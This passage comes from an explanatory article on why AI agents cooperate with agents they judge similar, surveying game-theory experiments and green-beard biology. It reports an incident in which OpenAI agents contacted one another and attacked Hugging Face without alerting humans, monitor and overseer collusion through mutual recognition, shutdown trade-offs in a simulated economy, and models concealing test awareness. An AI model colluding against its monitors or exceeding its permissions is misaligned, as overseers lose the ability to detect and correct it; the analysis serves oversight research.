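| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Jumps from never to always |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Climbs over several steps from never to always |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from never to always |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls back to 0% |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both actions throughout, with a slow rise |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Stays at zero |

The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. With only ten answers per score, a model that cooperated every time could still have a true cooperation rate as low as 74%. But chance is unlikely to explain the results, because six models showed the same rise across many neighbouring scores.

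The models also responded to the payoffs roughly as the theory predicts. When the researchers made each act of cooperation worth 5 or 10 to the co-player instead of 2, the threshold for cooperating fell from 1/2 to 1/5 or 1/10. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated nearly every time once the score reached 10% to 30%. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 doesn't change the threshold, and it hardly changed what the models did.

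Some models responded differently when the same similarity score was worded another way. A co-player that is 70% similar is also 30% different, but when the prompt gave the score as a difference, Claude Haiku stopped cooperating altogether and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%. Gemini behaved much as before. The researchers had already discarded a first version of the prompt, "you are X% similar to your opponent", because models interpreted it in at least three incompatible ways.

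The size of the payoffs can also matter, outside the range that Kundu and colleagues tried. *More at Stake* (2026) studied five models in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When no payoff was above 1, all five cooperated more when given a selfish persona than when given a cooperative one. At larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini cooperated more with the cooperative persona.

### Same score, opposite conclusions

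The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperate mostly out of self-interest. Kundu and colleagues had another language model check this reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Justifications based on the model's own payoff were prominent for every model at every score, and those based on the players' combined payoff were mostly absent. Superrational reasoning became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers.

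GPT-5.4 mini drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise. At 100% similarity, it applied the dominance argument, expected the other agent to do the same, and concluded that both would defect.

At a score of 80%, Claude Haiku sometimes calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, so it cooperated. At other times it argued like GPT-5.4 mini and defected. At 100% it always defected, perhaps because the higher score made it more confident that the co-player would follow the same argument for defecting. Kimi read a score of 50% as making the two actions worth the same, and at that score it cooperated in one answer and defected in another because defecting seemed safer.

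Researchers have also asked models about decision theory directly. In 2025 Caspar Oesterheld and four co-authors published a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb's problem and similar cases. One question is whether to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma between exact copies, where the second copy can't see the first's choice. According to Kundu and colleagues, that work found that more capable models favour evidential decision theory more, and Anthropic found the same trend in its 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7.

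This trend can be consistent with research, cited by Tewolde, in which models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperated less in social dilemmas, because an evidential decision theorist also defects against a stranger whose choice is unrelated to its own. If both trends continue, stronger models could defect more reliably against strangers and cooperate more reliably with agents they take to be similar. But a model's answers to a questionnaire may not predict its choices in a game, and Claude Haiku's answers show that one model can apply both decision theories to the same prompt.

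### Chicken and larger groups

In Kundu and colleagues' version of Chicken, both drivers get 0 if they both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. Without a similarity score, most models swerved about 90% of the time, as in the game's randomised equilibrium. With almost any score, most of them always swerved.

The exception was a score of 0%, at which Gemma always drove straight and Gemini swerved only 70% of the time. This has a rationale, since a driver completely different from its co-player might expect the co-player to do the opposite. But the co-player sees the same score, so two copies of Gemma that both received a score of 0% would crash every time.

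The models had the most trouble in a three-player public goods game with a pot that grows by half. The similarity equilibrium in this game is to contribute at any score above 50%. Only Gemini contributed at high rates, from a score of 60% upwards. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude Haiku never contributed.

Kundu and colleagues suggest one reason. If each of the other two players has a 50% chance of following, both follow only 25% of the time. But a contributor doesn't need both to follow. At a score of 60%, contributing returns an average of 1.1 points for each point put in.

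### Cooperating on the strength of a coin toss

Kundu and colleagues reran the Prisoner's Dilemma to find out whether models' choices depend on what a similarity score is based on. They named one of ten tests as the source of the score. Seven were existing benchmarks, on subjects such as moral dilemmas, personality, career interests and expert-level academic questions. One measured how the agents behaved in this same game. The other two were deliberately uninformative. An outside process tossed a coin or rolled a die for each agent, and the score was the share of results that matched.

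The prompt asked the models to think hard about how important the test was for their decision, but they cooperated at about the same rates whether the score came from questions about Newcomb's problem or from a questionnaire with items such as how much they would like to drive a bus. Claude Haiku became more cooperative when the prompt named any source for the score, and no longer defected at the highest scores.

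Gemini and Claude Haiku also cooperated when the coin or the die produced a high score. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated these scores as noise, and they did so inconsistently. At a score of 100%, one of them still cooperated about 25% of the time and the other 67%.

A model could reasonably suspect a hidden connection between the agents, because two independent sequences of 100 fair coin tosses would match in 80 or more places less than once in a billion tries. But a connection between their coins would not mean that their decisions were connected, and the prompt stated that the process ignored whatever the agents produced.

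Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated to some extent even when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was not available. Kundu and colleagues compare this to people being more helpful to strangers who share their birthday. They warn that a similarity score may work "merely as a persuasive label", and that someone could manipulate agents with invented scores.

### Similarity compared with contracts and mediators

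In all these tests the researchers chose the similarity scores themselves. They then measured how similar five of the models actually were, using 150 questions from each of four benchmarks, and had the models play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the measured scores. Mean payoffs could range from 1, if every model defected, to 2, if every model cooperated. With scores from the moral and personality benchmarks, payoffs averaged about 1.73 and 1.71 respectively, or roughly 72% of the possible gain over mutual defection.

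The table places these results beside CoopEval's:

| What the models had | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Contracts | 80% |
| Similarity score from moral dilemmas | 73% |
| Similarity score from a personality test | 71% |
| Mediators | 70% |
| Repeated play | 59% |
| Similarity score from Newcomb-like problems | 43% |
| Reputation, two versions | 32% and 23% |
| Nothing | 7% |
| Similarity score from expert-level academic questions | 2% |

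The ranking is only rough because the two studies used different models and different sets of games. CoopEval's figures are averages over four dilemmas, including a three-player public goods game, while the similarity figures come from the Prisoner's Dilemma alone. Similarity scores worked poorly with three players, so they would probably rank lower if both studies had used the same games.

The gap between 73% and 2% comes more from the tests than from the models. Each moral question has two possible answers, so two agents answering at random would agree about half the time. Some of the questions are also easy, such as whether a surgeon should follow procedure or make a critical mistake. Many of the academic questions have no answer options, and the models often gave different answers. Disagreeing about a hard mathematics problem is weak evidence of whether an agent will defect, but the models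 almost always treated it as a reason to defect.

Kundu and colleagues also let the models judge similarity for themselves. Each model read another's answers and explanations, without seeing its own answers, and rated how similar the two were. The ratings were nearly always high, even on the academic questions, where the models often disagreed. After rating one another on those questions, the models achieved about 62% of the possible gain instead of 2%. Across all versions of this method, the results ranged from 40% to 80%.

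That upper figure is less impressive than it looks. In this game, the share of the possible gain equals the share of decisions in which a model cooperated. One of the five models, GPT-5.4 mini, had defected in every earlier version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If it did so again, the five could cooperate in at most 80% of decisions, and only if the other four cooperated with GPT-5.4 mini every time. It would then get 3 from each of them and they would get 0, after being told through high ratings that it was like them.

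In CoopEval's simulations of a changing population, selection raised average scores under the established remedies to 0.992 with repeated play, 1.000 with mediators and 0.999 with contracts, because cooperating had become the more profitable choice. If scores fail to identify defectors, selection would favour the defectors instead.

### Two copies of the same model

In practice, an agent is more likely to learn that its co-player runs on the same model than to receive a percentage. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told thirteen models only that their co-player was the same model. Two copies of each model chose simultaneously, without communicating, in seven types of game with two to ten actions. Eleven of the models were small open ones with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and the other two, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, were commercial.

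A score of 1 means that the copies reached the best joint outcome and −1 that they reached the worst. A score of 0 matches the game's worst symmetric equilibrium, such as mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Gemini scored 1 in five of the seven types. The other models varied more:

| Game | GPT-5.6 Luna | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.86 to 1 | 0.7 to 0.9 for Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B |
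| Public goods | 0.47 to 0.60 | 0.7 to 0.9 for Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.47 to 0.60 | Mostly 0.2 to 0.65 |
| Chicken | 0.86 to 1 | −0.21 to 0.76, mostly near 0 |
| Battle of the sexes (like Bach or Stravinsky) | 0.47 to 0.60 | Mixed, with a low of −0.88 |
| Anti-coordination | 0.86 to 1 | Below −0.5 for several |

Sinishaw and colleagues report no control in which the prompt left out the statement about the co-player, so their results can't show how much the models' behaviour depended on knowing they faced a copy. That knowledge may have made little difference in Stag Hunt, since Kundu and colleagues' models mostly hunted the stag when told nothing about how similar the other player was.

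With the payoffs used in most examples so far, two players who choose at random in the Prisoner's Dilemma average 2 each, which is a score of 0.5. Most of the open models did no better than that. Small models that don't understand the game well could get such scores without reasoning about their copies.

The anti-coordination game gives clearer evidence that likeness can hurt. With two actions, copies that choose at random score 0, and copies that choose differently only a quarter of the time score −0.5. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5, so they did worse than if they had picked at random. Shuffling the order of the action labels between trials didn't prevent this, because both copies in a trial could still choose the same action.

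GPT-5.6 Luna's near-perfect score in the same game is harder to explain. Coin tosses alone can't achieve it with two actions, so there must have been some difference between the copies. The experiment ran them as Player 1 and Player 2, which would be enough of a difference if the copies could see those labels. But Sinishaw and colleagues write that the copies had no player index to break the tie, so the result remains unexplained.

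In a second set of games, two teams of two or three copies played each other, and only the number of team members choosing each action mattered. With two actions, every model scored above 0 in a threshold game, where each team needed a certain number of members to take part. Eight of the eleven models scored below 0 in three of the other games. With three actions, nearly all the scores were below 0. Only DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B still scored clearly above 0, and only in the threshold game.

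Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that each extra action multiplies the ways a team can divide up, making it harder for a copy to predict its teammates. This is plausible, but they played each team game only eight or nine times and left out Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna to save money, so the collapse was observed only in small models. Kundu and colleagues' larger models also did poorly with three players.

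### Does the name matter, or the expected choice?

An earlier controlled experiment showed that a shared name is an unreliable signal. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3, in a public goods game of 20 rounds. Each round, each player received 10 points and could put any number of them into a pot, which grew by 60% and was then split equally. The prompt described the opponent either as "another AI agent" or, falsely, by the model's own name.

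The effect of the name depended on the other instructions. When the instruction in both prompts was to maximise one's own payoff, GPT-4o contributed 3.0 points more per round if told it was playing itself, and Claude Sonnet 4 contributed 3.3 more. When it was to put collective welfare first, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less and Claude Sonnet 4 contributed 0.4 less. Some of these differences appeared in the first round, before either player had seen the other's choice.

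Long and Teplica then reworded the rules, stopped asking for reasons and no longer repeated in every round whom the model was playing. They had noticed that Claude Sonnet 4's responses sometimes showed irritation at the reminders, including a complaint in one game about "the SEVENTH reminder". After these changes, the effects mostly shrank. With selfish instructions, the increases fell from 3.0 and 3.3 points to 0.1 and 0.5.

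In a final version, four real copies of one model played together. Claude Sonnet 4 with cooperative instructions now contributed up to 2.5 points more when it knew it was playing copies. With selfish instructions, Qwen3 contributed more when it knew this, and Llama 4 contributed less. These experiments ran 50 or 100 games for each combination, so the inconsistency is unlikely to be noise. Copies of a model can react to its name, but they can't tell from the name whether they will choose alike.

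In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models, varying both who the co-player was and whether its choice would match the model's own. When the choices would match, the models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy. The apparent effect of self-recognition therefore came from expecting the same choice, as superrationality requires, and not from loyalty to the same model.

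Za and colleagues also found that telling models to be "rational" made some model families cooperate more and others less. This fits the split between GPT-5.4 mini and the models that cooperated in Kundu and colleagues' tests, because causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about what rationality requires when the other player is like you. A principal who adds the word to a prompt may get either effect, depending on the model.

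Agents can also work out for themselves how similar they are. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that models which plan ahead settle into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas, where standard theory predicts defection. According to Kundu and colleagues, the agents saw either a full history of their dealings with each other or a record of how both had played against the same third parties.

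Meulemans and colleagues explain the cooperation with a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with the rest of their surroundings. Such an agent is uncertain about how it makes decisions, so when it leans towards cooperating, it learns something about how a similar partner will decide. The records give it evidence of similarity that is harder to fake than a percentage stated in a prompt.

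However, records of play also give agents other reasons to cooperate. Agents that have dealt with each other before can reward and punish past behaviour, and a record of how a partner treated third parties is a form of reputation. A test that isolated similarity would compare partners who had been equally cooperative but had reasoned differently. Kundu and colleagues gave their models a single number partly to avoid this problem, but the models could not check whether the number meant anything.

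### A continuation, a fork or a stranger

An agent may also cooperate with a similar agent because it cares about it, even if it doesn't reason that their choices will match. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tried to distinguish these motives in GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1. They did so partly because outsiders couldn't tell whether the OpenAI agents that worked together in the July 2026 incident valued one another's success or were only using one another.

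In their simulated economy, models earn credits by completing tasks and pay 10 credits per round for their upkeep. A model whose balance falls below zero shuts down permanently. The model under test chooses between two packages. Each package determines what that model and one other model will do and earn. The other model makes no choice and never learns of the decision.

The prompt described this other model in one of several ways. It could be the model's own "continuation" or a "fork" of it, and in both cases the prompt specified the same weights and the same context, including the present choice. Other versions described a copy with a different history or a different model altogether. GPT-5.6 Sol treated them as follows:

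| Choice offered to GPT-5.6 Sol | Continuation | Fork | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value the other's credits as highly as its own | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shut down so that the other earns 10,000 credits | Usually | Almost never | Almost never |
| Let the other shut down to earn 100 credits itself | Usually | Less than half the time | Less than half the time |
| Give up tasks it prefers so that the other can have better ones | About half the time | Less often | Less often |

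GPT-5.6 Sol behaved as if it were maximising the total credits of itself and its continuation, regardless of which survived. The descriptions of a continuation and a fork differ in a single word, so any strategic reason to help a continuation applies equally to a fork. Perrault and Wilder conclude that the model has some concern for agents it regards as close to itself.

On a simpler reading, the model may have been looking after itself rather than another agent, because a "continuation" sounds like one's own future. Either way, its willingness to be shut down depended on one word, so the result is a poor guide to how two separately deployed copies would treat each other.

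GPT-5.6 Sol was also generous for strategic reasons. When told that future partners would see its choices, it gave more weight to other models' credits and gave up more of its preferred tasks. GLM 5.3 was broadly similar, but it protected other models from being shut down about as often in private as in public, which suggests that this part of its behaviour wasn't strategic.

Claude Fable 5.1 did not favour its own kind in the basic version, because it was generous to almost everyone. It valued other models' credits as highly as its own and accepted its own shutdown to keep others running. However, it was more willing to let a model shut down if that model spent its spare credits on video games. Making its choices public changed little.

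A third version of the prompt said that the economy was a training evaluation, repeated many times, and that each model's reward was its average credits. Copies could therefore all raise their averages by helping one another. But GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became more selfish, even towards copies. Only Claude Fable 5.1 began to favour its continuation and its fork over other models. Kundu and colleagues observed superrational reasoning in other models, but their prompt pointed out the similarity between the players and had both choose at once. The two results are compatible, and they suggest that some models won't apply such reasoning unless the prompt leads them to it.

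Perrault and Wilder also compared the models' choices with the reasons they gave. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning summaries sometimes contained almost no mention of the consideration that had changed its behaviour. This is a reason to be cautious about any explanation of models' cooperation based on their written reasoning, including the finding that they cooperate out of self-interest.

The models sometimes recognised that they were being tested. GLM 5.3 mentioned this in 19% of its answers to the basic prompt, and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. When the prompt told them they were being evaluated, they mentioned it in only 46% and 29% of answers, so models can recognise a test without mentioning it. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever mentioned it with any version of the prompt. The Prisoner's Dilemma is even easier to recognise than an invented economy, and a model that has read the arguments about copies and superrationality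 may be giving the answer it thinks is expected.

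## Can recognition be faked, and who is harmed when it works?

An agent that cooperates only with its own kind can be exploited by anything it mistakes for its own kind. Evolutionary biologists encountered this problem long before anyone raised it about software, because animals and even single cells sometimes help others that carry the same gene.

### Green beards

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carriers a visible label, enables them to notice the label on others, and makes them help anyone who has it. Richard Dawkins made the label a green beard in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), and such genes are still called green-beard genes. *Selfish genetic elements* explains that the helper and the recipient don't have to be relatives, because they only need to share this one gene.

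A mutation could remove the helping but leave the label, the green beard. Its carrier would get help from every green-bearded neighbour and give none, so it would leave more offspring than they do. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* calls such a gene a "falsebeard" and predicts that altruism based on green beards will be short-lived as a result. *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects* gives the usual conclusion that green beards should be rare. They can last only if the same gene produces both the label and the help, or if the genes for each are so close together that offspring nearly always inherit both.

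Biologists have since found a few. *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast* (2026) describes a gene for a surface protein that makes yeast cells stick together in clumps, which protect them from stress. The protein is both the label and the help, so a cell can't display it without helping to form the clump. Even so, cells without the protein harmed the others when the two kinds grew together, probably by competing with them.

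When slime mould cells gather into a body, some become spores and others die to form the stalk. *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum* (2024) studied mutants that cheat when mixed with normal cells. The mutants could cheat only if their recognition signal matched their partners', and those without the signal couldn't cheat at all. The cheats probably die out whenever they develop among themselves, because they then produce few spores.

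### The secret handshake

Recognition can also help a population out of a bad equilibrium, as the economist Arthur Robson showed in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990). In the Stag Hunt, for example, two stag hunters get 5 each, a lone stag hunter gets 0 and a hare hunter always gets 3. Suppose everyone hunts hares, players meet at random, and strategies that earn more become more common. Mutants that always hunt stags would earn more than the hare hunters only if they made up more than 60% of the population.

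Robson's mutant sends a signal that nobody else uses. It hunts stags with anyone who sends the same signal and hares with everyone else. If such mutants make up a share $x$ of the population, each averages

$$5x+3(1-x)=3+2x,$$

while the others still get 3. The mutants therefore do better even when they are very rare, and they spread until everyone hunts stags. A mimic that sends the signal but hunts hares gets 3 from an encounter that would have given it 5. Since cheating doesn't pay, the population stays in the better equilibrium.

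In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same trick works only for a while. Suppose everyone defects and gets 1. Mutants that cooperate with fellow signallers get 3 from one another, so they spread. But a mimic that sends the signal and then defects gets 4 from each genuine signaller. If genuine signallers make up a share $x$ of the population and mimics a share $y$, the average payoffs are:

| Strategy | Average payoff |
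|---|---|
| Send the signal, cooperate with signallers | $1+2x-y$ |
| Send the signal, always defect | $1+3x$ |
| Send no signal, always defect | $1$ |

Mimics always do better than genuine signallers. Once mimics outnumber genuine signallers by more than two to one, the genuine signallers also do worse than players who never signal, and cooperation collapses.

The handshake can thus move a population from one equilibrium to a better one, but it can't sustain an outcome that isn't already an equilibrium. This is why Robson is more hopeful about the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where his argument seems to make the evolution of cooperation "ultimately inevitable". In the repeated game, players who punish defection can sustain cooperation without the signal once enough of them have found one another.

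### Cycles of trust and mimicry

Mimics make a signal worthless, but new mutants can then start cooperating by using a different one. Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999) studied the resulting cycles in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*. In their model, cooperation occurs half the time on average as mutations become extremely rare. The published version (2001) claims only that it occurs "a positive fraction of the time".

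When mutations were more common, cooperation could last for long periods in the simulations. It was generally most common when mutual cooperation yielded much more than mutual defection and defecting alone brought little gain. But in some cases, a larger gain from defecting alone led to more cooperation.

In Wiseman and Yilankaya's model, sending the signal lowers a player's payoff, but this keeps mimics out only if it lowers theirs more than a genuine cooperator's. Suppose nearly everyone signals and cooperates, and the signal lowers a genuine cooperator's payoff by 0.5 and a mimic's by 2. Cooperators then get 2.5 each, which is more than a mimic gets (2) or a player who sends no signal gets (1).

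Detection can also protect cooperation. Suppose genuine signallers detect a mimic with probability $q$ and defect against it. A lone mimic among them averages $4-3q$. When $q$ is above 1/3, this is less than the 3 that genuine signallers earn. Detection has to be more reliable where mimics are already common. At $q=1/2$, genuine signallers earn more than mimics only if mimics make up less than half of all signallers. At $q=0.9$, they earn more until mimics make up about 94%.

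A third possibility is that players tend to meet their own type, as when slime mould cells develop beside their own clones. If players meet their own type with probability $r$ and a random player otherwise, cooperators do better than defectors when $r$ is above 1/3, the same threshold as for similar agents. A signal helps only if the probability that a cooperator's partner cooperates exceeds the probability that a defector's partner does by more than 1/3, so the signal must be tied to the behaviour it indicates.

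### What would an impostor have to do?

Software agents have several ways to recognise one another, and some are much easier to counterfeit than others:

| What an agent relies on | How an impostor could fake it | What would prevent this |
|---|---|---|
| The other agent's claim to be alike | Make the same claim | Nothing |
| Both running on the same model | Use that model and instruct it to defect | Checking its instructions as well |
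| A similarity score | Invent the score, or give matching answers in the test and defect in the game | A trusted measurer and a test of the decision at hand |
| The other agent's behaviour in trial runs | Behave well only in trials | Trials that look exactly like the real interaction |
| The other agent's code | Display one program and run another | Verifying which program is running |

Only code is like the yeast's sticky protein, because what an agent inspects also produces the behaviour. But a program that only searches its co-player's code for certain words is relying on a green beard, a marker that can be present without the behaviour.

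The signals that are hardest to fake are also the hardest for language models to get. One model can't read another the way a program reads code. A similarity score is easy to supply, but some models accept even a score that came from coin tosses.

### Good for the sellers, bad for the customers

Even perfectly reliable recognition can help players cooperate in ways that harm outsiders. Game theorists consider only the players when they call an outcome Pareto-optimal or fair. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the outsider is a prosecutor who questions two suspects separately and offers each a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. The suspects do better if both keep silent, which the prosecutor's offer is meant to prevent.

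Customers, like the prosecutor, can lose when the players cooperate. Suppose two shops buy an item for $6 and can sell it for $9 or $10. A hundred customers each buy one from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are the same. Each shop earns $200 if both charge $10 and $150 if both charge $9. If only one charges $9, it earns $300 and the other earns nothing. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and ordinary competition leads both shops to charge $9.

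If the shops use pricing programs that recognise each other, both can charge $10. Each shop then earns $50 more, and the customers together pay $100 more. If the higher price puts some customers off buying, the customers lose more than the shops gain. Kundu and colleagues' model gives a similar result in the Traveler's Dilemma, where sellers that are similar enough all charge the highest price. An investigator might find no agreement between the shops, because their programs never had to exchange a message.

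### Agents that should report each other

Some AI safety methods rely on one AI checking another. In debate, for example, two models try to expose flaws in each other's arguments, and in other schemes one model monitors another's work. Duclaux and colleagues define *collusion* as coordination that serves the agents' own preferences but defeats the purpose of such a scheme. If each agent would gain by reporting the other, but both prefer mutual silence to mutual reporting, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means colluding.

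With the usual payoffs, two agents that stay silent get 3 each and two that report each other get 1 each. The overseer wants them to report each other, as ordinary game theory predicts they will. Agents that recognise each other could instead both stay silent, using any of the methods that would help them cooperate for good purposes.

The overseer could respond by giving a reward $w$ for each correct report. Two agents that report each other would then get $1+w$ each. If $w$ is above 2, this is more than they would get if both stayed silent, so even exact copies would do better by reporting each other. This works only if the overseer can tell correct reports from false ones and the agents care about the reward.

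In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation made contact with one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, mostly to learn how an evaluation would score them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the research groups METR and Redwood Research, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that some agents knowingly risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. They found none that tried to alert a human. The agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages, so this was not cooperation without communication.

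Observers disagree about the agents' motives. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes them as doing "strange decision-theoretic" things that nobody had trained them to do. Wijk and colleagues mention a more ordinary possibility but didn't investigate it. One researcher said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, and this might explain why they acted on one another's requests. An AI system analysed the reasoning of 100 agents and counted 97 that wanted information about the scoring and 21 that mentioned helping their peers or something similar. The investigators didn't check these counts in detail.

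Perrault and Wilder think the public evidence can't settle the matter. The agents may have valued the group's success for its own sake, or expected similar agents' success to serve their own goals. Near-duplicates may also just coordinate easily. An agent that cares about its group should keep helping a copy even when their rewards conflict, but one that helps copies only because they share its goals should stop. Rewarding agents for reporting each other might therefore work on the second kind but not the first.

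The investigation had to rely on a possible colluder. There were far too many records to read, so Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although about 5% of the agents involved ran on that same model. They didn't notice it lying, but they couldn't rule out that it had given them a misleading picture.

### Agents outside the group

Other agents can also lose out, including those willing to cooperate. Suppose 70% of agents run on one model and 30% on another, and each agent cooperates only with its own kind. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the larger group then averages 2.4 per agent and the smaller group 1.6. The smaller group is equally cooperative and earns less only because its members meet their own kind less often. Users would have a reason to switch to the more common model, which would widen the gap.

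In Chicken, members of a group might swerve for one another and dare against everyone else. An outsider who swerves against a member gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both swerved. Members of two such groups crash when they meet, because both dare.

In 1998 Laurent Keller and Kenneth Ross reported that in fire ant colonies with several queens, workers with a particular gene variant kill queens that lack it, apparently recognising them by smell.

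This hostility to strangers comes from checking whether another agent is the same, when the useful test is whether it will cooperate. FairBot cooperates with any agent it can prove will cooperate with it, even one unlike itself. But this test doesn't help customers or overseers, because they aren't players in the game.

### Should designers encourage recognition or limit it?

Kundu and colleagues want to make similarity signals a practical way for agents to cooperate. If the signals can be made reliable, users would benefit even when their agents meet only once and have no contract.

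Duclaux and colleagues consider recognition from the overseer's perspective, treating what agents can learn about one another as something a designer should control. Full cooperation in their experiments generally required a minimum amount of information, so withholding information could prevent collusion, though not in every case.

The results also suggest that collusion wouldn't necessarily break down on its own. In a population of only DupocBots, none of the other seven programs in the study earns more than DupocBot. An overseer who replaced one colluding DupocBot with a defector would therefore give the others no reason to change.

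Both sides can be right, because they have different relationships in mind. Two agents that negotiate for different users should probably be able to recognise each other, at least if their agreement doesn't harm a third party, but a monitor and the agent it monitors probably should not. However, the same model may be used as both monitor and agent. A designer can hide an agent's code and instructions from its monitor, but can't easily stop the monitor from noticing that the work it is checking looks like its own. Using a different model as the monitor would help, though perhaps less than hoped, because models from different companies can be very alike.
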